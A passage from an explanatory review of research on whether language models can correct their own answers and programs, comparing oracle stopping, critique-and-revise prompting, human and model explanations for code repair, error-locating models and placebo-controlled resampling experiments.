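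The loop ran at most twice and ended as soon as the answer matched the correct one. Under this rule, GPT-3.5 (2023) rose from 77.95% to 85.43% on GSM8K. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that performance drops without the rule and give the figures in an appendix. GSM8K accuracy fell to 72.83%, and accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, fell from 64.56% to 46.06%. Only one of the eight benchmarks improved, by 0.39 points.

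In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model tries a task, receives feedback on whether it failed, writes itself a note about what went wrong and tries again with the note in its prompt. The source of the feedback varied. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, it came from comparing each answer with the correct one. When GPT-4 also had the relevant Wikipedia text, its accuracy on 100 questions rose from 68% to 80%. Retrying failed questions without the notes solved none of them, so the notes did contribute to the gain.

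For household tasks in a text-based game, the researchers wrote a rule that treated an attempt as failing if the agent kept repeating an action to no effect or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks. For programming tasks, the model wrote up to six tests of its own. This is closer to unaided self-correction because the model decided what to test, although an external checker still ran the code against them.

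Tests that a model writes can be wrong or too weak. With Reflexion, GPT-4 improved from 80% to 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, but fell from 80% to 77% on MBPP, where 16% of the programs that passed its tests were incorrect. On 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 solved 30 without Reflexion and 34 with it. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests but kept the written reflections, it solved 26. They concluded that without tests the model couldn't tell whether its program was already correct and made harmful edits. The drop from 30 to 26 is small, but it is in the same direction as RCI's results without labels.

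### Principles in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used critique and revision to produce training data for a less harmful assistant. They began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful responses. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to identify ways in which its response is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model replies that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy. When prompted to rewrite its response, it advises against the idea.

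The researchers wrote 16 such principles and drew one at random for each of four rounds. Each principle described a general kind of fault to look for, but not whether a particular response had that fault or where. The choice of prompts still provided much of the error detection, because first responses to them were often harmful, so the instruction to look for harm was usually justified.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether the critique was necessary by having models revise their responses without one. They scored revisions made with and without critiques using a separate model trained on human judgments of harmlessness. Critiques helped the smaller models but made no noticeable difference for the larger ones. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first responses.

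The improvement therefore didn't depend on an accurate diagnosis. A model told to remove illegal or dangerous content can do so without correctly explaining what was wrong. But the instruction to revise also named the kinds of harm to remove, so the comparison measures the value of the critique, not the principle. The revisions also lowered helpfulness scores as they raised harmlessness scores.

### How the correct answer protects accuracy

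Ending the critique-and-revise loop once the model's answer is correct can raise accuracy but never lower it. Suppose a model answers 76 of 100 five-option questions correctly, then revises by picking at random from the options it hasn't tried instead of critiquing its answer. If the loop ends at the correct answer, the 76 right answers stay unchanged. The first round of random picks fixes about 6 of the 24 wrong answers, and the second fixes about 6 of the remaining 18, so accuracy rises to about 88% without any critique. Without the correct answers, the first round would replace all 76 right answers and fix about 6 wrong ones, so accuracy would fall to about 6%.

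Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much earlier results depended on stopping revision once the answer was correct. They used prompts from the RCI and Reflexion papers and had each model answer, review its answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition the loop stopped when the answer was correct, and in the other the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. GPT-3.5 (2023) answered 1,319 GSM8K problems and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, while GPT-4 (2023) answered samples of 200 from each. Both models answered 100 HotpotQA questions.

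| Model and benchmark | Before revision | Oracle stopping | Unaided, one round | Unaided, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

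Oracle stopping improved the score in every row, but none of the twelve unaided results beat the starting score. Some of the drops are small enough to be due to chance, such as GPT-3.5's drop of a single question on HotpotQA.

GPT-3.5's gain on CommonSenseQA is close to what random choice would give. The questions have five options, and the invented example, which starts from almost the same accuracy, ends at 88%. GSM8K answers are open-ended numbers, so the gain there can't come from eliminating options, but some of it may come from having another try.

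Under oracle stopping, the model also reviews only wrong answers, so an instruction to find problems with its answer is always justified. Without the correct answers, the model gets the same instruction even when its answer is right. This probably explains much of GPT-3.5's drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options often look plausible and the model has been told that something is wrong with its choice.

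Huang and colleagues therefore also tried more neutral prompts on two other 2023 models. Llama-2-70B started at 62.0% on GSM8K. After one round, it scored 43.5% when told that its answer could be correct or incorrect and asked to report any serious problems, but 58.0% when asked to verify whether the answer was correct. GPT-4-Turbo started at 91.5% and scored 91.0% with the second prompt, a loss of one problem in 200. So a good prompt removed most of the harm for the stronger model, but self-correction still didn't improve its score.

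### The same instructions and the same cost

A person can also supply information by including a requirement in the critique that the first prompt left out. In one Self-Refine task, the model had to write a passage using 20 to 30 given concepts, and revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of them from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues noted that the original prompt did not clearly state that the model had to use all the concepts, while the feedback stage included a check for missing ones. When they added that instruction to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in a single attempt, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

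Constitutional AI has the same structure, because the model sees the principle only after it has responded. This is less of a problem there, since the purpose was to produce better training data, not to show that the model could find its own faults.

Revision also takes more computation than a single answer, so Huang and colleagues tested whether majority voting would use the extra computation better than debate, in which several copies of a model see and criticise each other's answers. They had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate the GSM8K problems, and compared this with sampling the same number of independent answers and taking the most common one.

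| Answers generated | Debate | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | not applicable | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

A single answer scored 76.7%. Debate improved on that, but voting improved on it more with the same number of calls. Huang and colleagues didn't make this equal-calls comparison for a model criticising itself. Their other results suggest that self-criticism would do badly, because two rounds of unaided revision scored only 74.7% with five calls to a slightly different version of GPT-3.5.

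### Gains reported in 2025

Later work reports gains from some of the same methods. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested them on about 100 questions from each of several datasets and averaged the results over models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 (all 2024). It also tested chain-of-verification, in which the model writes questions that check the facts in its answer, answers them separately and then revises. The table gives starting accuracy and the change in percentage points. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and MATH contains competition math problems.

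| Method | CommonSenseQA | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 79.96% | 18.56% | 86.46% | 75.12% |
| Step-by-step prompt, no revision | −1.93 | −2.04 | +5.50 | −2.53 |
| RCI | −3.67 | +1.42 | +0.54 | −0.20 |
| Self-Refine | +1.10 | +22.13 | +5.28 | +6.65 |
| Chain-of-verification | −1.42 | +18.85 | +5.77 | +4.18 |
| Reflexion without tools | −16.07 | +0.69 | −18.82 | −10.11 |

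The largest gains, on GPQA, are the least convincing. The starting accuracy was 18.56%, but GPQA normally has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. If the questions kept their options, the first prompt probably produced many answers that the scoring couldn't read or counted as wrong for some other reason, and revision may have fixed those along with real mistakes.

On GSM8K, the step-by-step prompt, which involves no revision, did as well as Self-Refine, so Self-Refine's gain there may come from longer reasoning rather than from finding errors. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the result on MATH, where the step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy and Self-Refine raised it by 6.65 points. The MATH result is therefore better evidence for unaided correction, though Tie and colleagues give no error bars for it and don't compare it with majority voting.

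RCI's results suggest that models had become less likely to make their own answers worse. In Kim and colleagues' appendix, RCI without labels lowered GPT-3.5's score by about 5 points on GSM8K and 18 on CommonSenseQA. In the 2025 averages, the GSM8K loss has disappeared and the CommonSenseQA loss has shrunk to under 4 points, but RCI still brings no clear benefit on either benchmark.

Tie and colleagues also measured correction and corruption separately, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet revising answers to questions from three of the harder datasets. Chain-of-verification corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and made 7.5% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, revision improves a model's accuracy only if it starts below about 84%. The answers came from several models, so this isn't purely a test of self-correction. Models trained to reason at length generally gained little, which Tie and colleagues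 attribute to the checking these models already do before they answer.

### Gains by task in 2026

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) compared self-correction across seven sets of tasks, testing five models without labels, tools or human feedback. Scores rose in 31 of the 35 combinations of model and task set, and 19 of the gains were statistically significant.

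The clearest gains were on Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a formula holds. For example, "(A or not B) and (B or C)" fails if A is false and B is true, because the first clause is false. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The share of right answers lost was calculated from the published counts.

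| Model | SAT, before and after | Right answers lost | Expert questions, before and after | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (2025) | 34.6% → 65.0% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 75.6% → 93.6% | 0% | 11.0% → 13.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 78.6% → 92.7% | 1% | 13.5% → 20.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (2026) | 60.7% → 82.9% | 1% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% |
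| Gemini 3 Pro on SAT, 2.5 Pro on expert questions (both 2025) | 97.0% → 100% | 0% | 34.2% → 35.4% | 27% |

On Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, the models kept nearly all their right answers and fixed many of the wrong ones. A model that solved each formula again from scratch would probably have lost more right answers, so this is good evidence that the models could recognise a correct solution without help.

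Scores also rose on the expert questions, but Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned about three quarters of its right answers there. Its score still rose because it had so few right answers to lose. A model that starts at 11% can gain from changing its answers almost at random, so a higher score after revision on these questions is poor evidence that the model detected its errors.

Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easily someone could verify an answer to each task in BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems. Tasks with higher ratings tended to benefit more from revision (rank correlation 0.65). The ratings are rough, but this pattern is consistent with the SAT results. Like Tie and colleagues, Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting or fresh attempts, so some of the gains may come from the extra computation.

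### Why the studies disagree

The 2023 and 2026 results mostly concern different tasks. To check a maths solution, a model often has to work through the problem again and may repeat its mistake, whereas it can check a SAT solution one clause at a time. The models also differ. In 2023, revision made GPT-3.5's passages worse even with an explicit requirement to include every concept, so a checkable requirement was not enough to make revision help that model.

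The missing instruction in Self-Refine and the losses from "find problems" show that prompts affect both stages. The baseline also matters, because an improvement over a single short answer may disappear against step-by-step reasoning or a majority vote. A model with low initial accuracy has little to lose from bad revisions. The later gains may still be real, but these factors make them weak evidence against the 2023 finding on mathematics, which came from older models and a stricter comparison.

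The case for critique and revision is strongest when the desired change is easy to recognise. Self-Refine's largest gains came on tasks such as changing the sentiment of a review or making a reply more engaging. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the revised reviews 75% of the time and the originals 21%. Evaluators also preferred ChatGPT's refined outputs to four separate first attempts, so extra tries alone don't explain the benefit. Huang and colleagues accept that models may be better at judging style and safety than at judging their own reasoning.

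These successes still depend on someone describing what would make an answer better. When asked to reverse sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback and 31.2 with generic feedback, and it failed entirely without feedback. When the goal is less definite, a model may keep revising its answers without improving them. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives clues to help a partner guess words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889.

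## Models repairing their own programs from human and model explanations

Models get a clearer signal about programs than about most answers, because a failed test shows that something is wrong. But the test doesn't explain the mistake. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) examined how much successful repair depends on who explains it. They had Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (all 2023) each repair its own programs for problems from HumanEval and from APPS, a collection of coding exercises and contest problems.

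Their procedure has four stages. A model writes a program, and an external checker runs the task's tests on it. If the program fails, a model receives the error message, or an input that produced the wrong output, and writes a short explanation of what went wrong. A model then uses the explanation to repair the program. Because the explanation is a separate stage, a stronger model or a person can write it without changing the other stages. As in other repair pipelines, the tests detect failures and determine when to stop.

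### Repairs compared with more first attempts

Each repair uses a model call that could have written a new program, so Olausson and colleagues compared repair with writing the same total number of programs independently. With GPT-4 on APPS, writing ten programs and repairing each once had 1.05 times the success rate of writing 20 new programs. Writing two programs and repairing each ten times had 0.97 times the success rate of writing 22 new ones. The best setting improved GPT-4's success rate by 8% in relative terms, while GPT-3.5 gained very little on APPS. Starting from several different programs worked better than repeatedly repairing the same few, probably because at least one of the starting programs was more likely to be nearly right.

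Better explanations made a much larger difference. On HumanEval, 9.1% of Code Llama's repairs passed the tests when it used its own explanations, 20.1% with GPT-3.5's and 39.3% with GPT-4's. On APPS, GPT-4's explanations raised GPT-3.5's repair rate from 4.7% to 11.5%, close to GPT-4's 10.8% on its own programs. GPT-3.5 could therefore write many fixes once another model had worked out what was wrong. The similar rates don't show that the two models write patches equally well, because GPT-4's failures were probably on harder problems. The explanations helped less on contest problems, where GPT-3.5's repair rate reached only 3.3%, compared with 8.6% for GPT-4.

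### Explanations from people

To test whether GPT-4's explanations also limited its repairs, Olausson and colleagues recruited 15 graduate students and one professional machine learning engineer to explain the errors in 40 failed programs that GPT-4 had written for 20 APPS problems. Two participants explained each program, which gave 80 human explanations to compare with 80 of GPT-4's own. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation.

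| Difficulty | Programs | Repairs that passed, GPT-4's explanations | Repairs that passed, human explanations | GPT-4's rate as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 28 | 42.6% | 62.2% | 69% |
| Interview | 6 | 19.3% | 45.7% | 42% |
| Competition | 6 | 3.7% | 14.7% | 25% |
| All | 40 | 33.3% | 52.6% | 63% |

Human explanations led to 1.58 times as many successful repairs as GPT-4's explanations did. In the published results for each program, human explanations did better on 20 programs, worse on five and equally well on 15. For 16 programs, none of the 50 repairs based on GPT-4's explanations passed, but human explanations led to at least one success for seven of these. For one of those seven, all 50 repairs based on human explanations passed.

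The participants had advantages that GPT-4 did not. They saw two of GPT-4's explanations along with the error message, and the instructions allowed them to run the code, use a debugger, and search online. GPT-4 had to explain the failure from the text alone, so some of the gap may come from those tools.

The main difference between the explanations was accuracy. On a quick reading, Olausson and colleagues judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be wrong, compared with seven of the human ones. People therefore gave 73 accurate explanations to GPT-4's 48, a ratio of 1.52, which is close to the 1.58 ratio in successful repairs. Accuracy could account for almost all of the gain from human explanations, although some repairs may have succeeded despite a wrong explanation.

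Olausson and colleagues also say that people are better at suggesting large changes and expressing uncertainty. But among the accurate explanations, nearly the same share suggested a large change, 29% of the human ones and 27% of GPT-4's. Seven human explanations expressed doubt, and none of GPT-4's did. Only two human explanations contained blocks of code, so GPT-4 was not simply copying a person's solution.

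### Where the error is and why it is an error

The experiment can't fully separate the value of knowing where the error is from the value of knowing why it is wrong, because no condition had a person only point to a line. The published examples suggest that the reason mattered more. One program names a winner only if a candidate has more than half the votes, but the task requires only more votes than any other candidate. GPT-4 found the faulty check but misunderstood the error, and proposed changing "more than half" to "at least half". That change would not have helped in the failed test, where the winner had four of 11 votes.

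Other programs have no faulty line to find, so marking a line would not convey what is wrong. In one task, an emperor must post as few soldiers as possible to keep two armies apart on a map. GPT-4's program searched for the path between the armies that needed the fewest soldiers. A participant explained that guarding one path leaves others open, and that the task probably needed a min-cut algorithm, which finds the smallest cut that separates two parts of a network.

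In an earlier experiment, Fan, Gao and colleagues tested locations without explanations (*Automated Repair of Programs from Large Language Models*, 2022). They used a code-editing version of Codex (2022) to repair programs that Codex had written for LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. The model repaired 15 programs when told "Fix bug in the program", 11 when given the number of a suspicious line, and 16 when given the text of the suspicious statement. Half of those 16 repairs involved changes outside that statement.

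This is weak evidence about the effect of correct error locations, because Fan and colleagues took theirs from a spectrum-based tool that had only one to three tests per task. Codex tried the ten statements the tool ranked most suspicious, so most of the hints it received were probably wrong. Even correct locations could have helped little, since 57% of the programs used the wrong algorithm and Codex repaired none of those.

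Experiments with newer models support the same distinction, although the models were fixing bugs from GitHub projects, not their own. In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave agents using GPT-4o (2024), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025) one piece of true information at a time. On average, the agents fixed 23.2% of bugs without help, 37.1% with the true location and 67.3% with the tests that a correct fix must pass. Tests are useful partly because an agent can run them and try again, but replacing the test code with a plain-language summary of the requirements reduced the benefit by only 4%. The agents had mostly lacked a clear statement of what the program should do, which a location doesn't provide.

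In *SHERLOC* (Tamoyan, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), one model searched a project and wrote notes on each suspected location, including the cause of the bug and a possible fix. Other models then used the notes to work on the SWE-bench Verified issues, and their success rate rose by an average of 4.39 percentage points. GPT-5.2 (2025), which could see the developers' fix, graded the notes. In the combination of model and agent that the researchers examined most closely, the grade for the proposed solution correlated more strongly with success (0.46) than the grade for the location did (0.36).

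Bugs that are easy to explain are probably also easy to fix, so these correlations don't prove that good explanations caused the successes. Better evidence is that removing the proposed solution from the notes lowered success more than removing any other part. Misleading notes lowered success too. Where the notes received a low grade, the success rate was 38.5% without them and 31.3% with them.

In *From Finding to Fixing*, too, GPT-5.6 Luna gained more from being told the cause of a bug than from being told which files contained it. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), models tended to repair security flaws in their own code better when given explanations by GPT-4o than when given direct warnings.

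### Repeated repair from a model's own critiques

More attempts may not help a model identify why its program is wrong. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports how GPT-4 (2023), GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025) repaired their own Python and Java programs in up to ten attempts. The models recovered from a failure 36 times as often on tasks where at least one of their other initial programs had passed as on tasks where all their initial programs had failed. Most successful repairs were therefore on problems the model could already solve some of the time, where a fresh attempt might also have worked.

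The first repair produced just over half (53%) of the total improvement. Of the programs that never recovered, about 38% came back as the same wrong program for ten attempts. That share was about 49% when the prompt included the full history of earlier repairs. Including the history didn't raise the overall recovery rate, and it lowered the rate on the hardest problems by 7.5 percentage points. A record of its own failures seems to help a model much less than an explanation from someone who understands them. These figures combine a 2023 model with two from 2025, so the newer models may get stuck less often than the average.

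Models trained to reason at length seem to benefit more from repeated feedback. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini (both 2025) kept improving from one attempt to the next, while the models without such training soon stopped improving. Syntax errors and crashes were often quick to fix, but errors in logic and algorithms remained difficult.

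### A small model that names the line

A separate model can also locate the error, and it doesn't have to be a strong one. Yao, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, *FLARE*, to find suspicious lines in programs that larger models write. Training took about ten minutes on a single graphics card and used 10,504 faulty programs by 11 language models, with the first wrong token labelled in each program. The small model reads the program together with the probability the larger model assigned to each piece of code when writing it. Low probabilities are a useful clue because models tend to be less confident where they make mistakes.

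On 100 failed programs from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, the small model's first guess was the faulty line 67% of the time. A prompted language model found the line 51% of the time, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the language model was told to look for "hallucinations" such as non-existent functions and was not given the task description. Another trained locator, LLMAO, reached 63%, which is too small a difference from 67% to tell which is better on 100 programs.

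The larger model then rewrites the program for up to five rounds, using the suspicious line and the public test results. The table shows how many tasks GPT-4o-mini (2024) solved with each kind of help, calculated from the published percentages. BigCodeBench consists of practical tasks that use software libraries.

| Help for the revision | LiveCodeBench (175 tasks) | BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
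| None (first program) | 77 | 413 |
| Suspicious line | 89 | 574 |
| Test results | 88 | 613 |
| Test results and suspicious line | 96 | 667 |

GPT-4o-mini gained 19 tasks on LiveCodeBench when it had both the test results and the line identified as faulty, and 11 (58% as many) with the test results alone. On BigCodeBench, it gained 254 with the line and 200 (79% as many) without it. The difference of eight tasks on LiveCodeBench could be chance, but the difference of 54 on BigCodeBench is less likely to be. Yao and colleagues didn't test whether a randomly chosen line would also have helped. Placebo-controlled experiments such as Jha's address that possibility.

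Newer models also benefited. On LiveCodeBench, GLM-5.1 (2026) solved 96 tasks at first, 122 after revising with test results and its own explanations, and 142 with FLARE. DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) solved 103, 132 and 143 at the same stages. These comparisons isolate the effect of the hint's source less well than GPT-4o-mini's, because the procedures also differed in other ways.

In one LiveCodeBench task, a program must choose foods within a calorie limit so that the lowest of three vitamin totals is as high as possible. The first program found the best total for each vitamin separately, as if each could use the full calorie allowance. The small model flagged the line that set up a separate table for each vitamin, and the larger model then switched to a method that chooses one set of foods for all three. Three other repair methods kept some version of the original mistake. Pointing to an error's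 location can therefore help a model find its cause when the flagged line contains the wrong idea and the model can produce a better one.

FLARE shows that the overseer pointing to an error doesn't always have to be a person, or even a model that could solve the task. People still labelled the training errors, but only once, not for every new program. The larger model's probabilities may also contain evidence of an error that the model doesn't use when simply asked to look for mistakes. It's unclear how much the probabilities contribute, since the experiments compare ways of combining them but don't test FLARE without them.

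For the same reason, a model's failure to locate errors when prompted doesn't prove that a system needs a person to locate them. A second model can help if it adds something the first one lacks. Li and colleagues found that when a weaker model first gathered tests, locations or other information for itself, its success rate rose by at most 4 percentage points. When a stronger model wrote the tests, the weaker model gained between 19 and 28 points. FLARE's small model is weaker in general but has specialised training, which is apparently enough for this narrower job.

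A trained locator's accuracy also depends on its training examples. FLARE's model found the faulty line in 93% of unseen programs from the benchmark it was trained on, but in 67% of those from LiveCodeBench. The small model replaces the overseer only in locating the error, and FLARE still needs the tests for the overseer's other work.

Yao and colleagues examined 418 programs that were still wrong at the end. In 253 of them, the hints had usually pointed to a useful region, but the larger model couldn't work out the change. In one task, k units of a product cost k² times its price, and the program must calculate how many products a buyer can afford. The solution is to keep buying whichever unit adds least to the bill, but the model never found this.

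## Located repairs compared with fresh attempts

Repair experiments usually give a model another attempt along with the help they test, and another attempt raises the chance of success by itself. If a model writes a correct program 10% of the time, at least one of eight independent attempts will succeed 57% of the time, even if the model learns nothing from its failures. Some of FLARE's results don't separate the effect of the help from the effect of extra attempts, because they compare programs revised up to five times with first attempts.

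Blind resampling with the same number of attempts controls for the effect of making more attempts. A placebo imitates the form of the help, such as an error notice or an edit of a certain length, but carries no information about the error, so an advantage over the placebo should come from that information. The compute-matched comparison by Olausson and colleagues in 2023 used fresh attempts as a control but had no placebo.

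### Four ways to try again

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, used both controls with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder (2024). Each model wrote one program for each of the 378 tasks in MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests. If the program failed, the model had up to eight retries in one of four conditions:

- Blind resampling: the model saw only the original task.
- Placebo: it also saw its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect.
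- Feedback: it saw the failed program with a failing input, the expected output and the actual output.
- Reflection: it saw the same feedback and had to explain the failure before rewriting the program.

The table shows how many tasks each model solved, calculated from the published percentages.

| Parameters | First program only | Blind resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
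| 1.5 billion | 214 (56.6%) | 283 (74.9%) | 260 (68.8%) | 260 (68.8%) | 260 (68.8%) |
| 3 billion | 226 (59.8%) | 294 (77.8%) | 268 (70.9%) | 278 (73.5%) | 281 (74.3%) |
| 7 billion | 268 (70.9%) | 310 (82.0%) | 303 (80.2%) | 306 (81.0%) | 313 (82.8%) |

With feedback, the smallest model gained 12.2 percentage points over its first programs, 6.1 points less than the 18.3 it gained by simply trying again (blind resampling). Without that comparison, the gain with feedback would look like successful self-correction. At 7 billion parameters, blind resampling and the best of the other conditions were statistically tied.

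The test output itself added little. Scores with feedback were 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points higher than with the placebo at the three model sizes, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A modest benefit is still possible, since even a difference of 10 tasks at 3 billion parameters could be due to chance. If anything, the comparison should have favoured feedback, because the feedback quoted inputs from the same tests used to score the programs.

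Blind resampling also used the fewest tokens at every model size. The smallest model generated about 63,000 tokens with blind resampling, 129,000 with feedback and 345,000 with reflection. However, blind resampling still used an external checker.

### Anchoring on the failed program

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to make small changes to it even when the task needs a different approach. To measure this, Verma scored the similarity of each attempt's text to the previous attempt's, with 1 meaning identical. Average similarity rose by 0.30 to 0.38 when the models saw their failed programs. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling.

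A good repair may change only one line, so high similarity isn't harmful in itself, but a near-copy that fails again uses up an attempt. Reflection made consecutive attempts somewhat less similar than feedback did and performed slightly better at the two larger sizes, which fits the explanation.

Another possibility is that any long prompt distracts a small model. Verma tested this by adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt and found no significant effect. This is evidence against distraction, but the comparison is imperfect because the examples accompanied first attempts and the failed programs accompanied retries.

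The loss also appeared in DeepSeek-Coder (2023), a model from a different company. The 1.3-billion-parameter version did 13.8 points worse with the placebo than with blind resampling, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version did 4.5 points worse. Verma concludes that anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is better, and reports a correlation of 0.96 between a model's initial accuracy and the size of its loss.

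That correlation is partly arithmetic, because a model that solves more tasks at first has fewer failures to retry. The loss was 14% to 18% of the failed programs for every model with up to 3 billion parameters, and 11% and 7% for the two larger models. The loss still seems to shrink in the larger models, but less steadily than the correlation suggests.

### Facts about the failure

Other experiments with small models found that true information about a failure can help. The main test in *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) covered 290 model-task pairs in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests. The models were two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and one of DeepSeek-Coder, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They had four attempts at each task per condition, and a program had to pass both the visible and hidden tests to count as a success.

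| Shown in addition to the task | Solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and facts from up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Facts from failed tests only | 15 |
| Failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

The generic advice served as a placebo for the facts, with the same program, instruction and number of bullet points. In 22 cases a model succeeded only with the facts, and in seven only with the generic advice. This is better evidence that the content of feedback matters than a comparison with no retry, because models also had four attempts with the generic advice.

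But the facts mostly made up for the harm of showing the failed program. In another condition, İşcan changed the blind prompt only by adding the instruction to write a corrected, different solution. The models solved 23 cases, close to the 26 they solved without it, so the instruction explains little of the drop to eight. The failed program probably explains most of it, though the longer prompt may also have contributed.

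Blind resampling and the program with facts each solved 20 cases that the other missed. Trying both would have solved 46 cases, although some of that gain would come from having eight attempts instead of four. The tie is a little surprising because İşcan selected cases in which eight fresh attempts had already failed, which should have put blind resampling at a disadvantage.

Follow-up tests gave little support for the advantage of true facts. In a separate sample of 60 cases, one succeeded only with the facts and three only with the generic advice. In another 69 cases, where the failed program already passed at least a third of the visible tests, the facts produced one more success than the generic advice. These samples are too small to show that the facts are useless, but they make the result from the 290 cases less dependable.

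A placebo can also test whether a model has learned from earlier errors. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, compared prompts containing patterns learned from past errors with placebo prompts that had the same form but none of that content. On 40 difficult cases, the learned patterns led to 10 successes and the placebo to 12, counting only visible tests. Training a small addition to the model's weights on its errors led to eight successes, the same as the model without the addition, while training it on errors matched to the wrong tasks led to 10.

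### An edit at the line the tests implicate

The model wasn't told where to make the change in any of these conditions. Jha tested whether a targeted edit at a location calculated from tests works better than a fresh attempt, using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (2024), Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-26B (both 2026). The programs came from HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench, and each model had 16 attempts per failed program in each of three conditions.

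In the faulty `middle` function, line 6 has the highest Ochiai score, so a located repair would delete that line and have the model fill the gap using the surrounding code. The placebo would do the same to a randomly chosen span of equal length, such as line 9. Blind resampling would ask for an entirely new function that returns the middle of three numbers.

A located repair requires tests that identify a place to edit. The visible tests did this for only 9.0% of the 488 failed programs, so Jha based the main comparison on the 177 for which a stronger test suite could do it, although a deployed system would not have that suite.

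| | Blind resampling | Line implicated by tests | Random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 10.1% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
| Programs repaired at least once | 49 of 176 | 12 of 177 | 2 of 177 |
| Attempts that left the program unchanged | 10.2% | 48.9% | 41.4% |
| Success among attempts that changed it | 11.3% | 8.5% | 1.9% |

On the 176 programs tested in both conditions, 4.4% of the located attempts succeeded. Blind resampling repaired 40 programs that the located edits did not, and the located edits repaired three that blind resampling did not. This split is far too uneven to be chance, and it is the opposite of what Jha had expected.

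The located edits did better than the random ones, accounting for 11 of the 12 programs that only one kind of edit repaired. With the three models combined, this difference is statistically significant. But Jha had chosen to judge the result separately for each model, and no single model showed a significant advantage after correction for multiple tests. The overall gain of 3.2 percentage points per attempt also fell short of the five-point standard Jha had set beforehand. The location probably helped, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

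Gemma 4's success rate per attempt was 2.9 points higher with located edits than with fresh attempts, but with only 34 programs this difference could be chance. Both Qwen models did clearly worse with located edits. For each, resampling repaired 19 programs that located edits did not, while located edits repaired one that resampling did not. For Mistral Small 3.2 (2025), which Jha tested later on 62 programs, those counts were 25 and 0.

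The results are less clear for the 44 programs whose errors a deployed system could have located. On these programs, 12.4% of fresh attempts and 10.7% of located edits succeeded. Ten programs could be repaired only by fresh attempts and two only by located edits, but the difference was no longer significant after statistical correction. The strong evidence against located edits therefore comes mostly from failures that a user's own tests would not have located.

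### Short edits and repeated lines

Fresh attempts also used more generated tokens than located edits, averaging 371.1 against 21.7, or about 17 times as many. All 16 edits together would take roughly as many tokens as one fresh program.

Even with the same number of generated tokens, the fresh program did better. A single fresh attempt repaired 10.1% of the programs, while 16 located edits together repaired 6.8%. Located edits did better only when the limit was under 372 tokens, too few for a whole program. This calculation leaves out the tokens read in the prompt. Including them would make the edits look worse, because the model has to read the surrounding program for each one. The threshold would also differ between tasks, because the average length of a fresh program ranged from 119 tokens on the shortest set to 1,213 on the longest.

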